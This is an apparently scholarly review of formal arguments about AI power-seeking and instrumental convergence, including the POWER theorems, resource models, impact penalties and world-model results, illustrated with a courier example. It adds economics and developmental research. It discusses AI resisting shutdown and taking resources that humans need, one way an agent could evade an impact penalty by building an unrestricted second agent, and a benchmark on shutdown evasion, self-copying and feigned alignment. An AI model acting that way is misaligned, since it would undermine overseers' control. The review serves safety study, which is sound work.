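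The result concerns where agents end up, not the route they take, so a robot may still pass through any given spot in a room. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals, because a few goals that benefit greatly can raise the average. They do not prove that agents accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they conjecture it for optimal policies with γ close to 1.

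### A known environment and an unknown goal

In all these proofs the environment stays fixed and the goal varies. Each agent knows its reward function and how the environment works, and it chooses the best policy. An agent at the fork that prefers one of the right-hand end states goes right to reach it. It has no use for the other two and would go right even if someone sealed them off. The theorem therefore gives the agent no reason to acquire surplus capability. Its prediction that the agent will go right depends on the observer not knowing the agent's goal, since more of the possible goals require going right than left.

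Kreps's formula for preference for flexibility and POWER both average the value of the best option across a set of cases. The cases are the agent's own possible future states in Kreps's formula, and the goals an observer thinks the agent might have in POWER.

The two calculations coincide if the agent at the fork does not yet know which end state would serve its goal. Suppose it treats the four rewards as independent and uniform, and learns their values once it enters a corridor. The right corridor is then worth 0.75 to the agent itself and the left 0.5, so it would give up to 0.25 of reward to go right. If it learned nothing before choosing an end state, both corridors would be worth 0.5. We therefore need four more premises to conclude from the theorem that an agent will prepare for the unknown. The agent must be uncertain about what will serve its goal, its uncertainty must be spread over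 outcomes in roughly the way the theorem spreads goals, it must expect to learn more before it has to choose, and the extra options must be worth more than the reward it gives up to get them.

The observer's prediction also depends on how much reward the agent loses by going right. If going right lowered the agent's long-run average reward by 0.3, it would still be the better choice under only about 45 per cent of goals.

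### A model of resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions are available there. An action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it chooses the best strategy its resources permit.

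The important case is a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's utility. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for such a region that produces resources at some point and eventually replaces any it uses, like a solar panel that generates as much energy as it took to build. If a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy involves acting on the region in a way that can yield resources. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy does so. The second result still holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

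Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but only in some regions. Suppose it starts with no energy, and there are three 0s in a region it values and three bits of any kind in a region it doesn't. Using only the region it values, it could burn one bit to change another and would finish with a single 1. If it instead burns the three bits in the other region, it can change all three 0s into 1s.

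Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the suggestion that a powerful AI would leave people alone. An agent that is indifferent to the region where people live would take its resources whenever it gained more than it used up in taking them. It would trade with people only if trade brought more than force. However, the model explains little about surplus. The agent knows exactly what its actions will do, so it never needs a reserve. In every case where the theorem shows that the agent must take resources, it has a use for them. When it has no use for them, taking them is one of several equally good plans, and it would be a worse plan if holding resources had any drawback, as it usually does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their agent is not part of its environment and has unlimited ability to compute the best strategy.

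### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems rarely find the best policy, but the theorems can be extended to agents that don't. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which means that changing the agent's goal redirects its choice.

A satisficer, for example, picks at random among the options whose value exceeds some threshold. If only the left end state at the fork is good enough, the satisficer goes left. Moving that reward to each of the right-hand end states gives three other goals, and under each of them the satisficer goes right. Similar pairings cover the goals for which several end states are good enough. For every rearrangement of the rewards that makes the satisficer more likely to go left than right, at least three make it more likely to go right. The same ratio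 holds even for an agent that always picks the worst option.

The argument extends to training. If a trained system's behaviour follows the reward when developers move it from one outcome to another, then most reward functions produce systems that pursue outcomes from the larger group. This result fits machine learning better than a theorem about perfect optimisers does. However, "most" here means most of all possible rearrangements of the rewards, and developers choose from a much narrower set. They usually reward a few recognisable features of an outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests, rather than assigning a separate number to every possible state of the world.

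### Random desires and weak biases

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines how an agent would choose if its desires were random. He assigns each possible world a value drawn independently from a symmetric distribution, with the same average for every world. Each world includes what the agent did as well as what happened, so an agent can dislike acquiring money even if it would like the results. Gallow finds that in a single choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour the first as the second, even if one action preserves the agent's life or gives it more resources.

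When there are three or more actions and the values follow a normal distribution, the agent becomes more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The value of an action that leads to one certain world can vary as widely as the value of any world, whereas the expected value of an action that might lead to many worlds tends to be closer to the average. The spread of an action's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for an even chance of two. The more predictable action is therefore more often the best of the set, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

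Gallow doubts that this bias favours the acquisitions on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own cognition does not know what it will choose afterwards, so the improvement may leave more to chance. But other capabilities make the future more predictable. The off-road equipment, for example, makes the courier's late fees easier to predict. If the bias affects acquisition at all, it should favour reliable safeguards over open-ended self-improvement.

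He also finds a bias towards keeping one's current desires, and another towards actions that allow more choices later. He illustrates the second bias with an agent that each day can either take a prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. Taking the first prize is best only if the agent prefers it to all the later ones. With four prizes and no penalty for waiting, an agent with random desires has a three in four chance of preferring to wait on the first day, by the same calculation as at the fork. Gallow's results agree with those of Turner and colleagues on this point.

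He argues that such a bias differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose that in every round an agent can leave safely or play Russian roulette, and that it faces the same choice again if it survives. An agent equally likely to adopt any complete plan will probably play in the first round, because only one plan leaves immediately. Turner and colleagues' theorem on keeping options open does not imply this, because no relabelling turns a certain exit into a lottery with a one-in-six chance of death. But it also does not imply that the agent would leave.

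Gallow's most general objection is that an agent may have to give up something it values more in order to acquire resources. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with little sacrifice. He answers that the size of the sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so nobody can assume it is small without assuming something about the agent's desires. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause an existential catastrophe.

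This objection defeats any argument that goes directly from "useful for most goals" to "most agents will pursue it". It is weaker against the narrower claim that agents will give up something to have more options. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be ample reason to worry.

### Why there is no single scale of power

Tarsney works with decision trees instead of Markov decision processes, so his results do not depend on rewards that arrive step by step. He equates an agent's power at a point in the tree with the set of lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about from there. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position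 with the larger set, because it can always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

On this account, an agent that survives has at least as much power as one that is destroyed, provided the survivor can do nothing and so produce the same outcome. Free information also never removes an option, since the agent can ignore it. Gallow objects that if "power" means an ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it is trivially useful. Tarsney replies that the results also apply to choices that do require giving something up. An agent that would gain power in every direction will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

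Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are two positions and four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, after which the other three are equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others with a sixth each.

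An agent that finds three outcomes excellent and one terrible prefers the first position, which guarantees it an excellent outcome, to the second, which leaves a one-in-six chance of the terrible one. An agent that finds only one outcome any good prefers the second position, which gives it a half chance of that outcome instead of a third. So an observer who treats all the outcomes alike cannot say which position an agent will choose without knowing how easy it is to please. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants protection against disaster, which may take quite different capabilities from those a hard-to-please agent wants for reaching a rare success.

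The observer's ignorance matters less if the agent could obtain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no other position would serve it much better. The agent might still not seek such power if getting it meant giving up too much, or if its prospects were good without it. Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less in a world with many competing agents, where no one can get close to complete control.

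### From the theorems to real agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about AI risk tend to merge. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents would pursue those things. The third, which is much stronger and which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that many agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

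Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not establish the claim about catastrophe. They concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and a system might resist shutdown while trying to save whales. This criticism is correct, and Turner and colleagues themselves write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. A defender can combine their results with the resource model, in which an indifferent agent takes what others need. But that argument also assumes that the agent is indifferent, or nearly so, and that it can take the resources easily. The objection does not refute the milder claim that agents will sometimes acquire useful capabilities, and Thorstad does not dispute that they might.

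In another objection, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do outside it, and the theorem then implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland. The fork shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If a modeller divides the left end state into five separate states, five eighths of goals favour going left, although nothing important about the world has changed.

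Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to how agents behave, including around shutdown. One could accept the second point and reply that plausible goals draw finer distinctions between outcomes in the world than between ways of counting sheep. That is reasonable, but it replaces a theorem about arbitrary goals with an empirical claim about the goals that training produces.

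Thorstad also argues that facts about rearranged goals reveal little about any particular agent. An agent whose goal favours shutdown will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of that goal would favour staying on. The rearrangements would matter if a slightly different design or training process could easily have produced them. Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they suggest that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Retargetability strengthens this reply by making the question testable, since researchers can change a system's reward and see whether its behaviour changes. Retargetability does not show which rewards developers will use or how well they will teach the goals they intend.

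Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, which Thorstad cites as evidence that advanced systems may avoid crude goals. The answer shows that the model could recognise the moral problem when asked about it, but it is weak evidence of how a system would behave during a long task if nobody pointed the problem out.

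### Attainable utility preservation

The idea of averaging over many goals also has a practical use, as a way to stop agents from changing their environment more than they need to. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a penalty for actions that alter how well an agent could pursue other goals. In simplified form, the agent receives

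R(s, a) − λ × average over *i* of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where *R* is the reward for its task, ∅ means doing nothing, and Q_i is the best value that the agent could then obtain for an auxiliary goal *i*. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute value means that the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Breaking a vase, for instance, prevents the agent from achieving any goal that needs the vase intact.

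Suppose an agent that does nothing will have access to one end state, and an action would give it access to two more. With uniform rewards as before, the action raises the average attainable value from 0.5 to 0.75, so the penalty is 0.25λ. If the action instead replaced the one end state with three others, POWER would still rise by 0.25, but the penalty would be 0.35λ. This is because the replacement would lower the attainable value for some auxiliary goals, and the penalty adds these losses to the gains instead of subtracting them.

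The first tests used small grid worlds, where the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the auxiliary goals were random. Later in 2020, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. The agents completed their tasks and avoided many side effects when the penalty used a single randomly generated auxiliary goal. These experiments measured unwanted damage to simulated environments, but did not test whether the penalty would restrain a capable agent with real opportunities to gather money, permissions or computing power.

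The penalty is also the same for a sensible precaution and a dangerous acquisition if both change the agent's abilities by the same amount. A λ setting that prevents hoarding might also stop the courier from buying equipment it will probably need. An agent might also evade the penalty by building a second agent that pursues the task without restriction, while the first agent's abilities stay roughly the same. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise a similar problem for satisficers, which could meet their threshold by building a powerful agent to do the work.

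## How past experience changes what an agent acquires

Two agents with the same goal may acquire different capabilities because they have had different experiences. Experience can change an agent's estimate of what it will need, and it can give the agent practice that makes related capabilities easier to acquire. If the estimate is mistaken, new evidence can correct it, but the agent keeps the skills it gained through practice.

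### Learning the odds of a blockage

Suppose the courier has a ten-period contract on a road it does not know. A blockage still costs 10 in late fees, and the off-road capability still costs 12. The courier models the blockage probability with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. It starts with Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 0.1 and carries about as much weight as ten earlier periods with one blockage. After *n* periods with *k* blockages, the mean becomes (1 + *k*)/(10 + *n*).

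| What the courier has seen | Estimated probability | Expected late fees still to come | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 10.0 | Wait |
| A blockage in period 1 | 0.18 | 16.4 | Buy |
| A quiet period 1 | 0.09 | 8.2 | Wait |
| First blockage in period 2 | 0.17 | 13.3 | Buy |
| First blockage in period 3 | 0.15 | 10.8 | Wait |

The courier nearly doubles its estimate after a blockage in the first period and should then buy at once. Waiting another period for more evidence would raise its expected cost from 12 to about 13.8, even if it made the best choices from then on.

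Two identical couriers on identical roads can therefore end up with different equipment because one was unlucky on the first day. If the true probability is 0.1, about 20 per cent of couriers with this belief will buy the capability at some point. They will have overestimated the danger, because the expected late fees in the remaining periods were less than 12. If the true probability is 0.2, the cheapest plan is to buy before the first period, but only about 39 per cent will ever buy. These mistakes come from too little evidence, not bad reasoning.

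The order of events also affects what an agent acquires. One courier meets a blockage in period 1 and then has nine quiet periods, while another has nine quiet periods and then meets a blockage. Both end with the same belief, a mean of 0.1, but only the first owns the off-road equipment. An observer therefore couldn't tell from their final beliefs which of them owns it.

### When early differences last

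The couriers' beliefs become more alike as evidence accumulates, but their equipment may stay different for much longer. If they have the same experiences after the first period, the gap between their estimates is 1/(10 + *n*), which falls from 0.09 after one period to less than 0.01 after a hundred.

One reason is that the contract may end before a courier has seen enough evidence to correct for an unlucky start. With only ten periods, one blockage can determine whether a courier buys the capability. Over 30 periods, both couriers would buy it before setting out, because even their initial estimate implies late fees of 30.

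The courier also cannot undo the purchase. If it could instead hire the equipment for 1.2 per period, which comes to the same 12 over the whole contract, it would hire whenever its estimate was above 0.12. A courier that met a blockage in period 1 would start hiring, then stop after six quiet periods, when its estimate fell below 0.12. A courier that had bought the equipment would still have it. Refunds would have an effect somewhere between those of hiring and buying.

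Differences also last when an agent's choices determine what it observes. If the courier with hired equipment drives cross-country every day, it never finds out whether the road was open. Its estimate stays at 0.18, and it keeps hiring until the contract ends, even if the road has been clear since the first day. A courier that stays on the road keeps collecting evidence, so it notices if it has underestimated the danger. Agents here correct excessive confidence more reliably than excessive caution, so they tend to hold more protection than they need.

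### How practice lowers the price

A courier that has driven on mountain tracks already has part of the training that the off-road capability requires. Suppose this reduces the capability's price from 12 to 8. Even if a practised and an unpractised courier start with the same belief about the road, a mean of 0.1, the practised one should buy before the first period and the unpractised one should wait.

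Practice can also make early choices reinforce themselves. Suppose a courier could deal with blockages by driving off-road or by using a boat, and each method costs 12 to learn. Once it has learned one, further equipment of the same kind costs 8, while the other method still costs 12. The courier will then stay with its original method unless the other would save it at least 4 more. Economists call this path dependence because the present choice depends on earlier ones, even if the first was made at random.

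An experimenter could separate the effects of belief and practice by showing both couriers convincing evidence that a new road is almost never blocked. The experienced courier would stop buying equipment if it had been buying because it expected blockages. It might continue for a while if it had been buying because equipment was cheap for it, since a low price can be worth paying to avoid even a small expected loss.

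### Sampling and specialising in animal development

Young animals face a similar problem, because a body or behaviour that suits one environment may be a poor fit for another. In *Balancing sampling and specialization*, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2011) modelled development as a series of steps in which an organism builds its adult form while trying to learn which environment it is in. According to the review *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, the model has two possible environments, such as a safe one and a dangerous one, and each favours a different form, perhaps fast-moving or heavily armoured. The environment never changes, but the organism starts with only an inherited estimate of which one it is in. At each step it can either sample a cue of fixed reliability or develop towards one of the two forms. Its fitness depends on how well its form matches the environment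 after a fixed number of steps.

An organism that samples too little risks building the wrong form, and one that samples too much has too few steps left to build the right one. The model predicts that organisms will sample early and specialise later, so early experience influences them more than the same experience would in adulthood.

Suppose the two environments are equally likely and each cue is right 80 per cent of the time. After two cues that agree, the organism is about 94 per cent sure. After two that conflict, it is back at 50 per cent. *Individual differences in developmental plasticity may result from stochastic sampling* (2011), by the same two researchers, proposes that chance differences in cues explain why some individuals are more adaptable than others. Those that receive consistent cues specialise early, and those that receive mixed cues keep sampling. With these figures,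 4 per cent of organisms get two misleading cues in a row and may confidently start building the wrong form. The couriers that bought equipment after an unlucky first day made the same kind of mistake. *Balancing sampling and specialization* also reports that organisms can develop for the wrong environment even when their environment is stable throughout.

How much an organism loses by sampling depends on what else it could do with the time. *Developmental feedbacks and the emergence of individuality* presents a later model in which each individual receives an imperfect cue at every step of development, so it can learn while it grows. This is closer to the courier's situation, since the courier sees the state of the road while making deliveries.

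### Skills and unpredictable childhoods

Psychologists have asked whether people who grow up in unpredictable conditions develop skills that suit those conditions. In *Cognitive Adaptations to Stressful Environments*, Mittal, Griskevicius and colleagues (2015) compared two mental abilities. Inhibition, the ability to override a dominant response, helps people keep to a long-term plan. Shifting, the ability to switch efficiently between tasks, helps them when opportunities appear and vanish quickly. They expected people with unpredictable childhoods to be worse at inhibition and better at shifting.

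In the first experiment, 103 adults were randomly assigned to read one of two news stories, one of which was meant to create a sense of uncertainty. They then did 90 trials of an inhibition task and 48 trials of a shifting task, and afterwards described their childhoods. Across the experiments, people with less predictable childhoods did worse at inhibition and better at shifting, but only when tested under uncertainty. Childhood poverty had no consistent effect on either ability. The final experiment repeated the shifting result with disadvantaged adults whose childhoods researchers had recorded at the time, so it didn't rely on memory.

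In the first experiment, Mittal and colleagues analysed the data from 75 participants and then recruited 28 more. This makes a false positive more likely if the decision to recruit more depended on the results of the first analysis.

*Adaptive habits*, a review of research on these abilities, describes a similar pattern in working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Adults who reported unpredictable childhoods were better at updating working memory when researchers had made them think about economic uncertainty, but worse in a control condition. They had no advantage in maintaining or retrieving information. Many psychologists interpret such results as adaptations to adversity. *Adaptive habits* proposes a complementary explanation, that people whose circumstances keep changing get frequent practice at updating what they know, which makes updating easier in similar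 situations.

Later evidence is less encouraging. A preregistered study, *Inconclusive evidence for associations between adverse experiences in adulthood and working memory*, used four tasks to measure working memory capacity and updating. None of the associations with threat, deprivation or unpredictability differed significantly from zero, but none was small enough to count as practically zero by the standard set in advance. The study measured adversity in adulthood, so it did not directly repeat the earlier experiments. *Math items about real-world content lower test-scores of students* describes the evidence for most such "hidden talents" as limited and, in most cases, mixed.

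The advantage may be limited to material that resembles the original environment. In *Modality Matters*, Paone, Davis and Cohen (2026) tested 357 children, with an average age of about eight, from two parts of the Naples area: Scampia, a neighbourhood with long-standing economic hardship, and Pozzuoli, which is less stressful. The two groups did about equally well on memory tests with abstract material, but the Scampia children did better when the material was social. Practice or adaptation could explain this result, but so could some other difference between the two places, since the children were not randomly assigned to them.

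Early experience may affect how children gather information as well as what they can do. *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* links children's own reports of unpredictability to how they explore. Their parents' reports of stressful or negative events predicted neither information seeking nor strategic exploration (for the latter, the odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no association). If the link is causal, children who judge their world to be unpredictable will explore it differently and so see different evidence about it later.

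All this research concerns people who did not choose their skills as investments. It supports the general idea that experience can favour one ability over another, but it gives no reliable figure for the size of the effect.

### What a competent agent must have learned

Training is also a form of experience. Developers give an AI system many tasks and adjust its parameters according to the results, which can teach the system what situations it is likely to meet and how to deal with them. Several theorems show that, under certain conditions, a system must learn how its environment works to become competent at a wide range of tasks.

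Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching the depot and then the bridge, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *P* is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

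√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses bets. Suppose an observer tells the agent that it can succeed by driving a road 50 times and meeting either at most *k* blockages or more than *k*. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. If the blockage probability is 0.2, "at most *k*" is the better bet when *k* is 10 or more, and "more than *k*" is better when *k* is lower. The observer raises *k* until the agent changes its choice, then divides that *k* by 50 to estimate the probability. An agent that makes these choices well must already have information about the blockage probability in its policy.

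For a probability of 0.1 and a δ of 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.064 for goals with 50 sub-goals and 0.020 for goals with 500. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For a probability of 0.001 and 50 sub-goals, the maximum error is about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem and still fail to prepare for rare but harmful events.

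Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve in the next step, even though its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. They also tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the researchers still recovered models with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

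The theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. It also assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that competence on a smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires δ to be less than one half, and the model that an observer can recover is less accurate.

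An agent may also have to infer from experience which of several environments it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that receive no label for their environment. Suppose two roads look identical from the depot, but the best choice there is to fit off-road tyres for one road and leave them behind for the other. To do nearly as well as possible on both roads, an agent must arrive at the depot with different memories in the two cases.

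The theorem also gives a minimum amount by which the agent's memories of the two roads must differ. Suppose the right action is better by 4, every good plan passes through the depot, discounting is negligible, and the agent falls short of the best possible result by at most 0.5 on either road. Its memory distributions for the two roads must then differ by at least 0.75, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The agent need not remember differences that never affect its best action.

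The courier that is learning about blockages doesn't satisfy this theorem's main assumption, which requires it to do almost as well as a courier that someone had told about the road. Ten periods do not provide enough evidence for that. The theorem describes what successful agents must remember, and an agent with little experience may be unable to succeed.

Adapting to changes in the environment requires knowledge of causes. For example, a courier may know that radio warnings and blockages occur together. If the radio station closes, the courier can adapt only if it knows that the warnings do not cause the blockages. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well across a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. The model is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent falls slightly short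 of optimal, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

This theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the relevant parts of the environment. It applies to a single decision to buy off-road tyres, because the tyres do not change how often the road closes. Clearing the drains makes blockages less likely, so the theorem does not cover that decision.

A world model is itself a capability, and an agent can use it for tasks other than the ones that led it to learn the model. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model is enough to find good plans for any well-defined objective, without more data about the new task. Training on a limited set of goals can therefore leave an agent able to pursue goals its developers never considered. But the theorems do not imply that the agent will gather tools or resources.

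### Whether reinforcement learning increases instrumental reasoning

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for signs of such goals at different stages of a language model's training. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The developers first trained the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming.

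The researchers gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 tasks from a test called InstrumentalEval. The tasks fall into six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each written answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

| Stage of training (7B model) | Instrumental answers |
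|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| DPO | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on three. The paper's abstract and body give slightly different p-values for this decline, but all are 0.03 or lower. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate of instrumental answers fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the same two stages. The researchers did not test the larger model's intermediate checkpoints.

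Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in reinforcement learning followed by a fall, but the evidence for the fall is better. Most of the rise happened during DPO, before reinforcement learning began. The checkpoints on either side of the peak at step 200 scored 34.2 and 38.2 per cent, and with only 76 tasks, the peak may be partly chance. Scoring was also least reliable at step 200, where a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 55 per cent of answers, compared with 69 per cent on average and 88 per cent for the final model.

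The limit on response length may also help explain the fall. The researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words. If later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, more of their responses may have been cut off before reaching a plan that the judge could score. The researchers themselves suggest that training may have made the model less likely to express such reasoning without removing whatever produces it.

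The test also measures only what the model writes about imagined situations. The model had no tools to acquire and no later task to use them in, and most of the six categories concern deception or resistance to oversight, not preparation for future needs. Its training rewarded correct answers to separate problems, which gave it little direct reason to gather resources. To test whether training teaches AI agents to prepare as the courier does, an experiment would need tasks where the agent can acquire something early and sometimes does worse later if it didn't.

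## How reversibility affects when capabilities are acquired and dropped

The harder an acquisition is to undo, the more reason an agent has to delay it and to keep it after the need has passed. Economists call an investment irreversible to the extent that the investor cannot recover its cost by giving it up. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant, which can only make steel and so loses its resale value just when its owner would want to sell. Cars and office equipment are partly irreversible, because even new ones resell for well below their purchase price. The courier's off-road training is completely irreversible, because the courier cannot resell it.

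### Refunds and waiting

Suppose the courier again has a ten-period contract, pays 10 in late fees for each blockage and can buy the off-road capability for 12. The road is now equally likely to be risky, with a blockage probability of 0.4 in every period, or safe, with no blockages. The average blockage probability is 0.2, as in the original example. At the end of the first period, the courier will learn from a survey which kind of road it is.

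Buying at once costs 12. A courier that waits expects to pay 2 in late fees in the first period. If the survey finds that the road is risky, the courier buys the capability, because otherwise it would expect to pay 36 in late fees over the remaining nine periods. If the road is safe, it spends nothing more. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8, which is less than 12, so the courier should wait.

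In the original example, the courier knew the odds, so it learned nothing by waiting. In this version, waiting would be worthwhile even without the survey. A single blockage would prove the road was risky, and a courier that waited for one before deciding would expect to pay about 10.9.

Now suppose the seller will refund *R* if the courier returns the equipment after the survey. The courier would return it only if the road is safe, so the expected cost of buying at once falls to 12 − 0.5*R*. This is less than 8 if the refund is more than 8. With a refund of 10, for example, buying at once costs 7 on average, and half of all couriers return the equipment one period later.

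The refund matters because buying early is a mistake only if the road turns out to be safe. On the risky road, the courier pays 12 for the equipment whether it buys now or later, and buying now also avoids the first period's late fees. Without a refund, waiting can be better however often the risky road is blocked. Even with a blockage in every period, waiting would cost 5 in expected late fees and 6 in expected equipment costs, a total of 11, compared with 12 for buying now. A greater danger therefore does not always justify buying a non-refundable capability immediately.

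Refunds have the opposite effect on couriers that already own the equipment, perhaps from an earlier contract. On a safe road, these couriers return the equipment if they can get a refund, but otherwise have no reason to get rid of it unless it costs something to keep.

### The Dixit–Pindyck investment rule

Few investors can expect a survey to resolve all their uncertainty on a known date. Pindyck starts with a simple case, then lets the uncertainty continue indefinitely. In the simple case, a firm can build a factory for $800 that produces one widget a year for ever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

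Future sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is worth $386 today. By waiting, the firm gives up a year's sales but avoids building a factory that would be worth only $550 if the price fell. It should build immediately only if the factory costs less than about $642 or, at the original cost, if the probability of a price rise is above 0.88. If it could never build later, it should build now, because it would expect to make $300 instead of nothing.

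The general rule is usually associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who wrote a 1994 book on investment under uncertainty, although Pindyck credits the model to McDonald and Siegel (1986). A firm can pay a fixed cost at any time to obtain a project whose value keeps changing at random. It should invest once the project's value reaches

V* = I × β / (β − 1),

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

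In this formula:

- *V\** is the lowest project value at which the firm should invest.
- *I* is the cost of investing, which the firm cannot recover.
- *r* is the risk-free interest rate.
- δ is the payout rate, the benefit that a completed project provides each year as a share of its value. The firm misses this benefit while it waits.
- σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value.
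- β combines the other quantities into one number. It is greater than 1, and it moves closer to 1 as volatility increases, which raises *V\**.

The traditional advice is to invest whenever the ratio of a project's value to its cost is at least 1. With interest and payout rates of 4 per cent, Pindyck's equations give much higher thresholds. They also give the value of being able to invest later if the project's current value equals its cost, so that investing now would yield no profit.

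| Volatility | Required ratio of value to cost | Value of being able to invest later, as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 0.45 |

The value in the last column is an option value, the expected gain from being able to choose after learning more. A firm that invests gives up this option, so it should count the option's value as part of the cost of investing. The result holds even if the firm does not dislike risk.

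A higher payout rate makes waiting more expensive. If it rises from 4 to 8 per cent, the required ratio at 20 per cent volatility falls from 2 to about 1.4. At a payout rate of zero, the firm would never invest, however valuable the project became. But the model assumes that the firm can invest whenever it likes, at the same cost, and get the project immediately. The courier cannot do that once a blockage has begun, so the zero-payout result does not rule out acquiring surplus capabilities, even though by definition they provide no benefit while events go as expected.

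### How uncertainty favours both holding and waiting

Uncertainty can increase both the value of having a capability and the value of waiting before acquiring it, so the rule is consistent with the earlier argument that an unpredictable environment makes extra capabilities worth acquiring.

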